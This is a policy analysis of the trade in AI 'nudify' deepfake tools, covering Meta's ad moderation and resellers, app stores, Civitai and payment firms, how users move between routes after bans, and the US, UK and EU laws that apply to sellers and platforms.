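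Politicians have begun to ask for the missing numbers. In August 2026, US Senator Warner (2026) asked Meta when it had identified and removed a set of ads containing child abuse imagery. He also asked for a list of every nudify ad from Meta's Chinese advertising partners that Meta had removed in two years, including each ad's run dates, views and price, and whether Meta had kept the money. The senators who wrote in November asked for yearly totals of rejected and removed nudify ads, and how many Meta had caught without outside help. They gave Meta until December 9 to reply.

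At least 5,909 of the 11,336 ads in the September audit, or 52%, promoted web domains or came from publishers that Indicator had already documented and reported to Meta. A list of these domains and publishers would have caught the ads without anyone judging a picture or a caption. Sellers would have switched to new domains, which they can buy cheaply, so the list would not have stayed this effective for long. But Meta apparently hadn't made them do even that. Meta told Indicator that the findings were another case of criminals adapting their tactics to get around moderation, but that explanation fits the other 48% of the ads better.

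### A week to review a report

The worst nudify ads contained sexual images of children. Meta's review should catch these ads if it catches any, because such images are illegal almost everywhere and are not a borderline case. The Tech Transparency Project's *Meta Ran Hundreds of Paid Ads with Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* found 332 such ads that had run in 2026. Most showed an AI-altered photo of a child, and several of the photos were of real children. Of these ads, 298 led to AI image or video apps in Apple's or Google's store. In 182 cases, researchers confirmed that the advertised iPhone app could nudify people or put them into sex videos.

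By September 1, Meta had removed 183 of the ads from its library. It removed the other 149 within hours of receiving the group's findings on September 2. Meta could act quickly once it had a list, but finding the ads among millions of others is harder.

The group had earlier used Meta's ordinary reporting form to report 129 running ads one at a time, marking them as involving the sexual exploitation of someone under 18. Meta took at least a week to review the reports. It replied that 73 of the ads didn't break its rules and that it had already removed the other 56. In one case the researchers reported an ad on the day it began, when it had reached four people in the EU. It reached another 330 there before Meta took it down. An audit like Indicator's would count this ad as removed.

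Meta also took down one ad but ruled that an identical one complied with the rules, although matching copies was among the measures it had announced in June 2025. After the first 53 of these ads became public in August 2026, Meta said that many predated its new AI technology for blocking ads at upload. The Tech Transparency Project then found hundreds more that had run since the first findings.

Meta's published statistics may also be wrong about the ads it did catch. It had filed 113 of the 332 ads under adult-content rules or a general notice that didn't mention children, and corrected the records only after the researchers pointed this out. San Francisco's city attorney, Chiu (2026), asked Meta in *Advertisements Containing AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* to test its systems periodically and publish the results. Those tests would need to check how Meta classifies ads as well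 as whether it removes them.

The 332 ads reached about 29,000 people in the EU, but their reach varied widely. Two of them reached more than 2,500 people each, together about a sixth of the total.

### Eleven resellers

Chinese companies advertise on Facebook and Instagram to reach customers abroad, although China blocks both platforms. Nearly all of these ads pass through eleven large agencies, known as resellers, that Meta has authorized. The Tech Transparency Project's *Meta’s Chinese Partner Behind Deluge of Nudify Ads* examined one reseller, the Beijing company GatherOne, using the advertiser and payer names that EU law requires Meta to publish.

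The researchers found 210 Facebook pages whose ads named GatherOne. Together these pages had run 30,800 ads for face-swap and other AI apps. They confirmed that the apps advertised by 43 of the pages could nudify women, and those 43 pages had run more than 7,600 ads. The true number is probably higher, because they tested only free features and some of the apps were no longer in the stores. They did not measure how many people installed an app because of the ads.

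Meta had removed at least one ad from 179 of the 210 pages (85%), but it often let the pages keep advertising. At least two dozen did so afterward, including one that ran 340 more ads after Meta had removed one for breaking its rules on child exploitation. Meta also kept doing business with GatherOne, the agency behind the ads and pages, which received four awards at a Meta event for its agencies in January 2026.

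Reuters reported in December 2025 that Meta shields the resellers' accounts and doesn't act immediately when its software flags their ads. The resellers also share their accounts with smaller agencies. Several of these agencies, including one associated with GatherOne, approved obvious financial scam ads that a Reuters reporter submitted. If this reporting is right, nudify ads from resellers could stay up even after Meta's software had flagged them, and better detection would make little difference.

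It is less clear how much of the trade runs through resellers. Only about 40 of the 11,336 ads in Indicator's September audit appeared to be connected to GatherOne, based on the names on them. Of the 332 ads with child abuse imagery, only a handful named a reseller. Three resellers had placed these, and some promoted apps that disguise a user's location, not AI tools. Both counts are minimums, because many ads gave no payer or a nonsense name, and an agency could have placed some of those.

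### What Meta earns from banned ads

Katie Paul, who directs the Tech Transparency Project, told Indicator that Meta has the technology to stop nudify ads at upload but would lose revenue by using it. Meta has already earned money from the ads it removes late. Warner asked whether Meta keeps that money.

The best evidence on ad networks' motives concerns fraud. Indicator's *Supercharge your skills for 2026* recounts that Reuters obtained internal documents in late 2025 and reported that Meta earns billions of dollars a year from scam ads. Meta's revenue from China was $18.35 billion in 2024, about a tenth of its total. According to Reuters, Meta had calculated that about 19% of that money came from ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. The Star's *Deepfake political scam ads surge on Meta platforms, watchdog says* (2025) reported that 63 scammers had spent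 $49 million on Facebook and Instagram, an average of nearly $780,000 each.

Meta said it had removed or rejected more than 46 million ads from resellers in 18 months, according to Fortune (2025). It also said it had found over 99% of the reseller accounts that broke its fraud rules before anyone reported them. Neither number shows how many banned ads ran. Rob Leathern, who once ran ad safety at Meta, told Fortune that tolerating scams is bad business in the long run, because people who stop trusting ads are worth less to every advertiser.

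Nudify ads probably earn Meta very little. Indicator estimated that the 4,215 ads it found in 2025 reached more than a million people worldwide. On the generous assumptions that five million people each saw an ad twice and that it charged $10 per thousand views, the ads would have earned Meta $100,000. Meta told the Hong Kong court that CrushAI had cost it $289,000 in investigations, enforcement and dealings with regulators. On figures like these, Meta would make more money without nudify sellers.

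The revenue Meta would lose by tightening the system that nudify advertisers use explains its conduct better than the revenue it earns from their ads. Stricter checks on new accounts would also slow down honest advertisers, and penalties for resellers would put billions of dollars of Chinese advertising at risk. This would also explain why Meta quickly deletes whatever researchers report, which costs it almost nothing, but is slower to punish an agency. The explanation is an inference, since the internal documents that Reuters described concern fraud, not nudify apps.

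### Google, Apple and the adult sites

Nobody appears to have published a comparable audit of another ad network, so the evidence against Meta doesn't show that it is worse than the rest. In April 2026, however, the Tech Transparency Project found Google and Apple running ads for nudify apps in their own app stores' search results, and Google showed some of them in a row of sponsored apps. The companies had already reviewed these apps for their stores and were then paid to promote them. An app store that sells ads has an advantage over Meta because it can install and test the app before accepting the ad.

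Google's wider network is harder to assess. By late 2025, reporting by Indicator and its founders had led Meta and Google to remove thousands of nudify ads, but Indicator gave no separate figure for Google. In *(Don’t) Look at This Photograph*, Graphika analyst Matthew Patane names nine platforms that carried ads or other promotion for nudify services between August 2025 and March 2026, including TikTok, Reddit, Pinterest, X and YouTube. He doesn't separate paid ads from ordinary posts, so the list shows how widely sellers promote themselves but not how many ads each company sold.

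Nudify sellers also advertise on adult websites. Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in Apple and Google stores* reports that many face-swap app developers advertise on pornography sites while keeping their store listings tame. Explicit ads that Meta's rules forbid are normal on pornography sites, so reviewers there would have to reject nudify ads for the lack of consent rather than the nudity, and no audit shows whether any do.

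### Checking the advertiser instead of the ad

Reviewing each ad gives sellers the advantage, because ads are easy to change. Patane found nudify ads that used hints and censored pictures instead of explicit wording, and that linked to harmless-looking pages. An ad network could instead find out who is paying and refuse all of that customer's business. Going by the figures in the CrushAI complaint, Meta's reviewers had to judge 87,000 ads correctly to keep CrushAI out. Banning its accounts would have taken 170 decisions, or perhaps one if each account had been tied to a verified company.

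Meta evidently didn't know, or didn't check, who many of its advertisers were. EU law requires it to name whoever pays for an ad and whoever benefits. In 2025, Indicator and the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies online deception, found nudify ads whose listed payers were "ddd" and "111". Many of the Facebook pages behind the ads belonged to people who don't seem to exist. The names on Meta ads shown in Singapore and Taiwan were more accurate, so Meta can collect better information than it does in Europe. This doesn't show that Singapore and Taiwan had fewer nudify ads.

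A seller can get around an identity check by finding another identity. Meta says it banned KeLing Technology, a Hong Kong company that WIRED linked to the network of disguised apps, from advertising in 2025, but that the company kept trying by other means. After WIRED's inquiry, Meta took action against 11,600 advertising accounts, nearly four for every ad it said it had found. Many of those accounts may have been spares, or may have run ads that Meta didn't count. Identity checks would make spare accounts harder to get, since a seller would need a real person or a registered company behind each one. Identity is therefore a better control point than a web domain by the test that Levchenko and colleagues applied to spammers, though probably worse than a merchant bank account.

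Sellers may also not need their own accounts. Patane describes a network of Facebook pages that ran ads for four nudify services, which suggests somebody was renting out the pages. If the owner of such a network passed an identity check, the sellers behind the ads would stay hidden. Banning the owner would still hurt all four services if Meta applied the ban to every page the owner controlled.

Resellers are the main weakness of advertiser identity checks. GatherOne, a reseller with public corporate records, a known controlling shareholder and a long relationship with Meta, would have passed any identity check. Meta's Ad Library listed it as the advertiser on thousands of nudify ads, but this changed nothing until the Tech Transparency Project published its name. Checking a reseller does not show who its clients are, and checking the clients would require the reseller, which earns a commission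 on each ad, to report on them honestly.

Identity checks would therefore need penalties that fall on the verified company, even when it is an agency placing ads for others. Meta has only eleven authorized resellers in China to watch, about as few as the 13 banks in the spam study, and losing access to Meta would cost any of them far more than a nudify seller could pay. GatherOne's response to the report suggests that this pressure works. It told the researchers that it had stopped accepting new advertising accounts for nudify, face-swap and AI girlfriend services, but it didn't say that it had closed existing ones.

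Researchers could test identity checks by counting nudify ads before and after one country requires the checks, then comparing the change with that in a similar country without the requirement. They would have to search for the products as well as known advertiser names, because sellers who move to a rented account would otherwise appear to have quit. Nobody appears to have run this test for nudify ads, so the case for identity checks rests on how sellers behave under the present system, not on a measured fall in ads.

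## Where do sellers and users go when stores and ad networks shut them out?

When a store removes a nudify app, the operator's server keeps running and customers can still reach it through a browser. The easiest move for a seller, though, is to another listing in the same store. In March 2026 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue searched Apple's and Google's stores for words common among nudify sellers and found numerous apps. In June the same searches returned none. But in October the Tech Transparency Project searched for more ordinary terms and still found apps with blander descriptions.

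Outside the stores, a would-be user can turn to an open website, a Telegram bot, a sideloaded app, a forum where strangers make images on request, or a model run on their own computer. These routes require very different amounts of skill, money and risk, which largely determines how many people give up after a ban.

### What each route demands

Websites are the easiest alternative for customers, who need no more skill than for an app and usually pay a dollar or less per picture after a few free tries. Websites may also check age less strictly than stores do. Of the 181 nudify sites the institute identified, 163 were open to British visitors in April 2026. Two of those verified that visitors were adults, 61 only asked them to click a button saying they were, and the other 100 did neither. A 13-year-old blocked by a store's age rating can therefore often use one of these sites in a browser.

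Customers take a risk when they buy from these sellers. The registration records of 144 of the 181 domains hide the owner's name, and customers give this unknown person a photo and often payment details. Sites also disappear, as four did during the 2024 study by Gibson and colleagues.

Using a Telegram bot takes hardly more skill for anyone already on the app. The institute found two channels for sharing generated images, each with about 74,000 members, though some members may only view images and not make any. According to a 2024 WIRED investigation that the institute cites, Telegram seemed to remove nudify bots only after journalists asked about them, and new ones soon appeared. Some sellers link to a backup in a bot's description so that existing customers know where to go if Telegram deletes the bot, but new customers have to search again.

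Removal can still cost existing customers money. Medeiros and colleagues quote Reddit users asking in October 2025 what had happened to a nudify service on Telegram. One lamented losing unused credits, and another linked to an alternative.

Nobody seems to have counted how many people sideload nudify apps. Nudify sellers, unlike stalkerware sellers, can deliver their product through a browser, so they have little reason to make customers install a file by hand.

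Asking a stranger on a forum is free, but it exposes the request and the victim's photo to everyone there, and it usually fails. Medeiros and colleagues counted 26,523 requests for images or tools in one long-running series of 4chan threads between June and November 2025, and 983 (3.7%) got a reply that supplied anything. Of the 17,702 requests for someone to make an image, 62 (0.4%) did. The true rates are probably higher, because the researchers' software tended to miss relevant replies. Requests may succeed more often on a board set up for them. On the one that Cui and colleagues studied, a single user produced 780 fakes in 41 days.

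Running a model at home costs the most to start. Cui and colleagues report that a common image model needs 8 gigabytes of graphics memory, which an ordinary gaming computer may have, while a video model needs 24, which is out of reach for many users. They also found step-by-step guides that assume no knowledge of machine learning. After setup, each picture costs almost nothing and no company sees it. Payment firms and platforms have almost no influence over this route.

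| Route | Skill | Money | Main risk to the user | Evidence of scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website | Using a browser | Free trial, then about $1 a picture or less | An unknown operator holds the photo | 181 sites, 40.1 million unique visitors a month |
| Telegram bot | Using the app | Similar | The bot disappears with unused credits | At least 36 bots, users uncounted |
| Sideloaded app | Installing a file by hand | Unknown | Harmful software | No count |
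| Forum request | Writing a post | None | Public exposure, and probably no answer | 26,523 requests in 165 days on one set of threads |
| Model at home | Following a long guide | A capable computer | Little exposure to companies | 24,105 fakes in 41 days on one board, some made with hosted tools |

Sellers and users can also turn to companies that run open models on their own servers for software developers. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) found 3,930 catalog entries at two of these companies for image models advertised for purposes that at least one large repository forbids or restricts. Most of the models in the study were for sexual content in general, and few targeted real people. Developers who use these services don't need a powerful computer, but the hosting company can refuse a model or filter its output.

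### After MrDeepFakes closed

MrDeepFakes was one of the largest websites for sexual deepfakes, mostly of celebrities. It grew out of a ban, opening a week after Reddit closed its deepfake forum in 2018. It shut down in early May 2025, saying that a "critical service provider" had permanently ended its service. A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish real or AI-made intimate images without consent.

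In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) treated the two events as one shock and measured what happened on three other forums. For each forum, they compared the deepfake section with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of the forum's other pornographic sections chosen because it had closely tracked the deepfake section before the shock. The synthetic control estimates what would have happened without the shock.

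Activity rose above that estimate on all three forums. Over the following 23 weeks, 4chan's request board averaged 3,294 more posts a week than expected. A forum the researchers did not name had 737 more posts and 111 more newly active contributors a week. The AI section of another unnamed forum had 103 more posts and 11 more contributors, though its sections for fakes and celebrities did not change significantly.

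To check whether chance could explain the rises, the researchers repeated the calculation for each ordinary section as if it had been the target. Each deepfake section that had grown departed further from its estimate than any ordinary section did. This is weak evidence for 4chan, because the test included only ten boards and any one of them had a one-in-ten chance of ranking first.

The study shows convincingly that the shock did not suppress activity on these forums, but its evidence that users had moved there from MrDeepFakes is weaker. Activity on the first unnamed forum began to exceed its synthetic control in mid-March, weeks before either event. AI tools were also improving quickly, which would increase activity in a forum's AI sections but not in its ordinary pornography sections, so the synthetic control can't filter out that growth.

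MrDeepFakes was also probably too small to account for most of the new activity on 4chan. It collected 48,734 posts from 1,880 contributors over its seven years, or about 130 posts a week, and 4chan's board gained 25 times that weekly number. The ratio is rough because the 4chan count includes requests and replies, while the MrDeepFakes count covers only posts with images or videos.

The study also does not measure how the closure of MrDeepFakes affected viewers. It counts only people who post, and most visitors to such a site only watch. If many of those viewers never found another site, the closure did some good that would not appear in data from the three forums.

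### Civitai and its card processor

Civitai had long banned making sexual images of real people on its site. But it hosted both models that imitated real people and models of explicit acts, which users downloaded and combined elsewhere. 404 Media had reported on this since 2023. According to *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* (Maiberg, 2025), the site's policies had done little to reduce its role in the trade.

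In April 2025, Civitai tightened its rules under pressure from payment companies. It banned several kinds of sexual content, stopped people earning money from content showing real people and made that content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. Its card processor dropped it anyway. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported that from May 23, users could not pay by card for new memberships or for the credits they spent on making images.

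The day before that cutoff, Civitai announced that it would remove every model and image based on a real person, even harmless ones. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) called the change "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners". Payment pressure set the deadline but was not the only cause, as the company also cited the Take It Down Act and the EU's AI Act.

By October 2025, Civitai was accepting cards again, on a second site limited to non-sexual content (Civitai, 2025). The company said its moderation system had persuaded the payment firm Stripe to work with it. Its original site still allowed sexual images, which users had to buy with a different type of credit. Payment firms had therefore changed what Civitai hosted and separated its sexual content from its card business. In July, 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*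 reported that a rival, Tensor.Art, had "temporarily" restricted pornographic and celebrity models, also because of payment firms.

Civitai had venture capital investors, a public name and a lawful business that needed card payments. Few nudify sites have as much to lose, and many can take cryptocurrency instead. One busy site that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue studied also recruits private individuals to collect customers' money through their personal payment accounts and pass it on, so a payment firm searching for the site's own merchant account would find nothing.

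Payments to the people who promote nudify apps may be easier to disrupt. Medeiros and colleagues tracked mentions of such apps on six Reddit forums. One app was mentioned most until October 2025, when its operator changed its terms to let it end reward programs and take back credits. Mentions of it then fell sharply, and most of the rest were complaints about lost credits, though some users moved to other apps. The operator made this change itself, and the study can't prove that it caused the fall. But if promoters stop when the rewards stop, a company that cut off an app's affiliate payments could reduce advertising that never passes through an ad network.

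### How many deleted models came back

Civitai's ban also shows how far a repository can withdraw models that users have already downloaded. Users set up a chat group to copy the site's models before the ban, and it soon had over 100 members. Civitai removed many models sooner than the group expected. Maiberg reported that one member said thousands could not be saved, and that a prolific maker of sexual fakes complained that the loss really affected him.

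The 5,000 or so models that 404 Media later found on Hugging Face were roughly a tenth of those that Civitai had deleted. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) surveyed 221,304 model add-ons on Civitai before the ban and classed 33,804 as imitations of real people. Measured against those 33,804, the share found on Hugging Face would be about 15%. Both estimates include only copies that reporters found on one site, because copies kept on people's own computers or shared privately can't be counted.

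Two other studies report much higher percentages, but these are not the share of deleted models that survive, because both studies began with models that had survived. Cui and colleagues collected links to 1,451 sexual models from 4chan and the guides that its users shared. Nearly all the links led to one archive, and the original host had deleted 63% of the models there at least once. Wang and colleagues identified 8,318 harmful models in an archive and found that 997 of them, or 12%, had disappeared from Civitai and were still available. The percentage is higher in the 4chan study because people there have most need to share an archive link when the original is gone.

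Wang and colleagues also describe a sudden migration to the archive, where 79% of the harmful models added in April 2025 arrived on the 24th, the day after Civitai tightened its rules. This looks more like somebody copying Civitai in bulk than thousands of developers each deciding to leave. It happened a month before the ban on models of real people, and only 935 of the study's 23,947 models were built to imitate a real person.

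The archive stores few files itself and mostly points to copies elsewhere. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of the files to Hugging Face, where just 424 accounts had uploaded them. Four-fifths of the collections containing these files had a blank description or none, so visitors and moderators couldn't easily tell what they held. Hugging Face relies heavily on user reports, and users are unlikely to report a file they can't identify.

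Hugging Face's rules forbid sexual content made without explicit consent. In July 2025, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* described dozens of models on the site that plainly broke this rule, including one that produced sexual images of a teenage-looking version of an actress. Hugging Face removed some of the models after the reporters sent it a list, but it left others up and did not ban the most active uploaders, who still had many similar models there.

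With so few uploaders, Hugging Face could remove much of the archive's supply by acting against their accounts. Uploaders can open new accounts, so the company would also have to recognize the files. Wang and colleagues suggest that repositories share hashes, short codes computed from a file's contents, so that one site can spot a model that another has banned. Exact matching would catch a copy named "Test model" as easily as one named after a celebrity, but it would miss an altered file.

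Evidence of what users did after Civitai's ban is thinner. Medeiros and colleagues found that mentions of models and other tools on 4chan spiked in July and August 2025, and suggest that the ban may have pushed this activity there. Their data begin on June 9, after the ban, so they can't be compared with activity before it. One user wrote that July that people now had to make new celebrity models privately. He said he couldn't find any for two women he named, so the ban had made the models scarcer at least for him.

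### Hosting and sign-in

Nudify websites get many of the services they need from well-known companies. *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* (Lakatos, Indicator, 2025) examined 85 of these sites. Based on the sites' code, Amazon or Cloudflare appeared to host or deliver the pages of 62. Customers could sign in with a Google account on 53. Some sites took card payments through PayPal, Coinbase and similar firms, directly or through an intermediary.

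Later counts show no sign that suppliers are withdrawing from these sites in general. Toward the end of 2025, five of the ten leading sites that Indicator tracked used Cloudflare and six offered Google sign-in. In March 2026, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that 104 of the 181 sites it examined used Cloudflare and another 28 used Vercel. The samples differ, so the counts can't be compared to tell whether any supplier has become stricter. The institute found no evidence that these suppliers knew what their customers were selling.

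Losing one supplier can close a site for good, as happened to MrDeepFakes. But the institute points out that nudify sites use standard tools that let them move quickly to another provider, and a site can also have a spare domain ready. A refusal by Cloudflare alone would probably cause days of disruption. Because so few companies handle so much of the business, a joint refusal by the main providers would push sellers toward less reliable and more expensive ones.

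Sign-in services are even easier to replace, since a site can ask for an email address and a password instead. Denying nudify sites Google's sign-in button might still put off some customers, because the button lets a hesitant visitor open an account in seconds and its familiar logo makes an anonymous seller look more respectable. Nobody has measured how many customers a site loses without the button. Sites have to register with Google to offer it, so Google could check registrations against the lists of nudify domains that researchers already keep.

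### What search engines could take away

Unpaid search results brought the ten busiest nudify sites the institute identified a quarter of their visits, nine times as many as display ads. If search engines delisted all ten sites and the people who would have searched found no other way to reach them, the sites would lose that quarter, and more over time as fewer new customers discovered them.

They would probably lose less at first, because articles ranking the "best" tools would still lead users to them unless search engines removed those articles too. Nudify videos on YouTube, which Google owns, also brought 1.8 million visits in three months, although YouTube's rules forbid links to sexually explicit sites.

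There is little evidence on where sellers and users go. Regulators such as eSafety can order a delisting, but no published study seems to have compared a nudify site's traffic before and after it was delisted. If searchers behaved as they did after Google's ban on pharmacy ads, delisting would hurt new nudify sites more than well-known ones.

Search companies can evidently recognize a request for these tools. The institute asked six AI chatbots, including Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot, for a list of nudify apps, and all six refused.

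### Does displacement cancel a ban?

The evidence that people move elsewhere when they are shut out is mostly about enthusiasts. People who copy thousands of models in a weekend, or post on a deepfake forum every week, have the skill and motive to continue their hobby elsewhere. The archive and the three forums show that they did, or that others took their place.

Indicator has the best before-and-after figures on ordinary customers. Visits to ten leading nudify sites rose by 4% over six months in which MrDeepFakes closed, Civitai banned models of real people and Meta sued CrushAI's owner. One site reached 1.98 million visits in October, more than double its earlier average. If it was among the ten, the other nine together probably lost visits, which would suggest that customers were moving between sellers while the total barely changed. But most of those actions did not restrict how customers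 reached the ten sites, so the steady traffic is weak evidence of what a ban on the sites themselves would do. No comparable figures exist for revenue.

The rival claim that every move loses casual users is true of some moves. Moving from a website to a model at home requires a good computer and working through a guide, and moving to a forum usually means getting no answer. A teenager who wanted to make one picture of a classmate will usually give up at that point. Moving from an app store to a website takes no new skill and hardly any money, so a store ban mainly loses people who found the app by chance, through a search suggestion, an ad or a ranking. The number lost depends on whether search engines and social networks lead them to the website instead.

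Store bans work better when search engines and payment firms also act. If users can find another tool on the first page of Google's results, a ban can lose most of its effect. If they would have to learn to run a model themselves, the same ban could stop most of the people whom Freed and colleagues would call UI-bound.

Researchers could use existing data to test whether users move to websites after stores remove their apps. Apple and Google removed 58 listings after the January 2026 audit, and the institute has traffic estimates for 181 websites from December to March, though it published only the monthly average. A jump in February, especially in direct and search visits, would suggest that app users had moved. However, xAI restricted Grok's image editing in the same month, and some of its users may have gone to the same sites. Repeating the comparison around the April removals would avoid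 most of that overlap, but the stores removed only 22 listings then, so the effect may be too small to detect.

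## What does the law require of app stores and ad networks?

Apple, Google, Meta and the payment firms mostly wrote their own rules on nudify tools and decided how strictly to enforce them. Few laws required them to act, because lawmakers had focused on the people who make or share the images.

California's 2019 law let victims sue anyone who intentionally created or distributed a sexual deepfake of them. Making one took considerable skill at the time, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 621* (2025). In England and Wales, it is a crime to create a fake intimate image of someone without their consent, or to ask another person to create one. Parliament passed that law in 2025, but the government brought it into force only after the Grok scandal, according to Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026). These laws cover people who make,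 request or distribute the images, but not the seller of the app used to make them or the store that lists it.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 621* (AB 621, 2025) extends liability to companies that help deepfake services operate. The UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a crime to supply a nudify tool. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) adds such tools to the practices that the EU's AI Act prohibits. Two broader laws are also relevant: the US Take It Down Act, on intimate images, and the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), on online platforms.

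| Law | What it targets | Applies from | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 621 (California) | Making and publishing sexual fakes, or knowingly or recklessly helping | January 1, 2026 | $25,000 per violation in a prosecutor's civil suit, or $50,000 if malicious |
| Take It Down Act (US) | Publishing intimate images; ignoring requests to remove them | May 2025 for publishers, May 2026 for platforms | Prison for publishers, civil penalties for platforms |
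| Crime and Policing Act (UK) | Making or supplying a nudify tool | June 29, 2026 | Three years in prison |
| AI Act, as amended (EU) | Selling or using a nudify tool | December 2, 2026 | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| DSA (EU) | How platforms handle illegal content, ads and wider risks | August 2023 for the largest platforms | 6% of worldwide turnover |

### Images, tools and Section 230

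Since May 19, 2026, the Take It Down Act has required websites and apps that host users' posts to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown or someone acting for them. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the rule.

This duty covers the image but not the tool that made it. A woman who finds a nudified photo of herself on Instagram can demand its removal, but the Act gives her no right to have the app that made it removed from a store. The app's operator probably doesn't break the ban on publishing if it sends the picture only to the customer who ordered it. A report from a watchdog such as the Tech Transparency Project doesn't start the 48-hour deadline unless the watchdog is acting for the person shown.

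Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a US law from 1996, is the main obstacle to suing app stores. It bars courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of material someone else supplied. Courts have often applied this protection to app stores, according to Malwarebytes' *AI nudify apps spark legal scrutiny of Apple and Google's profits* (2026). Section 230 also protects a service that removes objectionable material in good faith. A US store therefore runs little legal risk whether it lists a nudify app or refuses it.

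Section 230 doesn't block federal criminal prosecutions, and it protects companies from liability for other people's content, not for their own conduct. In 2022 a federal judge in California applied that distinction to lawsuits over casino-style games. He ruled that Section 230 blocked claims that Apple, Google and Facebook had hosted and promoted the games, but not claims that they had processed players' payments. Other courts don't have to follow his ruling, but it shows how a claim against an app store might survive.

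### How AB 621 reaches a store

AB 621 lets victims and public prosecutors sue anyone who "knowingly facilitates or recklessly aids or abets" the making and publishing of a sexual deepfake. Because knowledge is usually hard to prove, the law also lets them send a company a notice with evidence that its services are keeping a "deepfake pornography service" running. The notice must name the service and describe the company's help. If the company hasn't taken all necessary steps to stop helping within 30 days, the court presumes that it is liable.

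The shortcut applies only if the "primary purpose" of the site or app is to create sexual fakes. A site that advertises undressing people in photos clearly qualifies, but a face-swap app that many people use for jokes may not, even if it can also make sexual fakes. A seller can therefore gain some protection by describing the product blandly.

Without the shortcut, a prosecutor has to prove that the store helped knowingly or recklessly. AB 621 treats the operator of a dedicated service as having made and published every fake itself, but for a general-purpose app, the prosecutor would apparently also have to show that somebody made a fake and then released it to the public. A boy who nudifies a classmate's photo and keeps the result on his phone may not count as having released it.

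Sellers can't hide behind their small print. Under AB 621, a rule telling users not to make images without consent is no defense.

The size of the penalties is uncertain because the law doesn't define what counts as one violation. If a court counted each of 13 offending listings as one violation, the penalty at $25,000 each would be $325,000, a negligible sum for Apple or Google. If it counted each payment, 40 purchases would cost a store $1 million.

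AB 621 extends liability to third parties, which Daily Journal's *Assembly Bill 621* calls perhaps the law's most significant feature. But the law exempts any conduct that federal law protects, specifically naming Section 230, and a state couldn't override federal law anyway. App stores can therefore be held liable under the new provision only if a court agrees that Section 230 doesn't cover what they did.

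### San Francisco's letters

Chiu tested that theory in July 2026 by sending Apple and Google letters demanding that they remove 13 apps, eight from the App Store and five from Google Play. The listings mostly presented the apps as face-swapping tools, but his investigators found that they could put a person's face on an explicit image or generate a fake nude, according to TechSpot. He accused the companies of aiding the sale of illegal deepfakes by hosting the apps, processing their in-app payments and keeping a share. The claim about payments is the strongest part of the accusation because it concerns the companies' own conduct.

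The choice of face-swap apps made the "primary purpose" test harder to meet, but the investigators looked beyond the store listings. 9to5Mac's *Apple ordered to remove 8 AI nonconsensual undressing apps* reported that one app's website displayed more than a dozen styles of image, many of them sexualized pictures of women, and that another's advertised "free and uncensored" videos. Store reviewers can also read a seller's website, which is good evidence of what a product is for.

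According to InternetUA's *Apple та Google мають видаляти додатки для оголення зображень людей* (2026), the letters also argued that both companies had been on notice for almost a year that they were processing payments for illegal purchases. AB 621 had been in force for less than seven months when the letters were sent, so a warning from 2025 probably couldn't have started the law's 30-day period. The warning could still help prove that the companies knew about the payments.

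Apple replied that it had removed three of the eight apps and was closing their developers' accounts. It said it was also in contact with four other developers, who had to fix violations or lose their listings, which leaves one app unaccounted for. Google said that it had already deleted hundreds of apps with nudification features, but that doesn't show what it did about the five in the letter. Malwarebytes counted 10 of the 13 apps as still available, which assumes Google had removed none of its five.

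Chiu's 28-day deadline for the companies passed in mid-August, and no lawsuit against either appears to have followed. In September he was still describing his office's work on nudify apps as investigations. In May, EPIC (2026), a privacy group, had joined a coalition of 55 organizations in asking state attorneys general to take legal action against both stores, but no attorney general appears to have done so. Sherman (2026), who directs campaigns at UltraViolet, the coalition's leader, complained on December 3 in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* that the stores were still hosting Grok.

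San Francisco has sued the sellers themselves, with some success. By June 2025 its lawsuit and investigation had shut down ten websites, and one operator, Briver LLC, had agreed to a permanent injunction and a $100,000 penalty, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025). By February 2026 the city had sued the operators of 22 nudify tools, according to Mantzarlis's *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers* (2026). The Institute for Strategic Dialogue counted 181 nudify websites a month later, so suing sellers one by one reaches only part of the trade.

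In September Chiu made a different argument against Meta, in a letter that didn't mention AB 621. Federal law requires an online service that knows of apparent child sexual abuse material to report it to the national clearinghouse as soon as reasonably possible. Chiu asked whether Meta had reported the ads containing such images, and warned that a failure to report could also break California's law on unfair competition.

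Section 230 is less of an obstacle to this argument, because it expressly leaves federal law on child exploitation intact and the duty to report falls on Meta itself. Meta's mislabeling of 113 of those ads also matters legally under this argument. Meta could say it had no knowledge to report if its reviewers thought they were looking at adults, but the label doesn't excuse a failure to report if they knew the pictures showed children. Chiu again gave Meta 28 days to reply and reserved the right to go to court.

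### Britain's offence of supplying the tool

The UK offence applies to anyone who makes, adapts, supplies or offers to supply a "thing" for use in generating intimate fakes. A thing can be a program, a service or information in electronic form. This covers a website or a Telegram bot and, on its wording, a file of model weights that somebody has fine-tuned to undress people. Prosecutors must show that a reasonable person would think the thing was made or supplied for that use, which probably protects the developer of a general image model.

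Someone charged with the offense has a defense if they took all reasonable steps to prevent the tool from producing fakes without consent. A face-swap developer with a working nudity filter could use this defense. Most of the developers whose apps Daffalla and colleagues tested had no working filter, but prosecutors would first have to convince a court that such an app was for making nudes.

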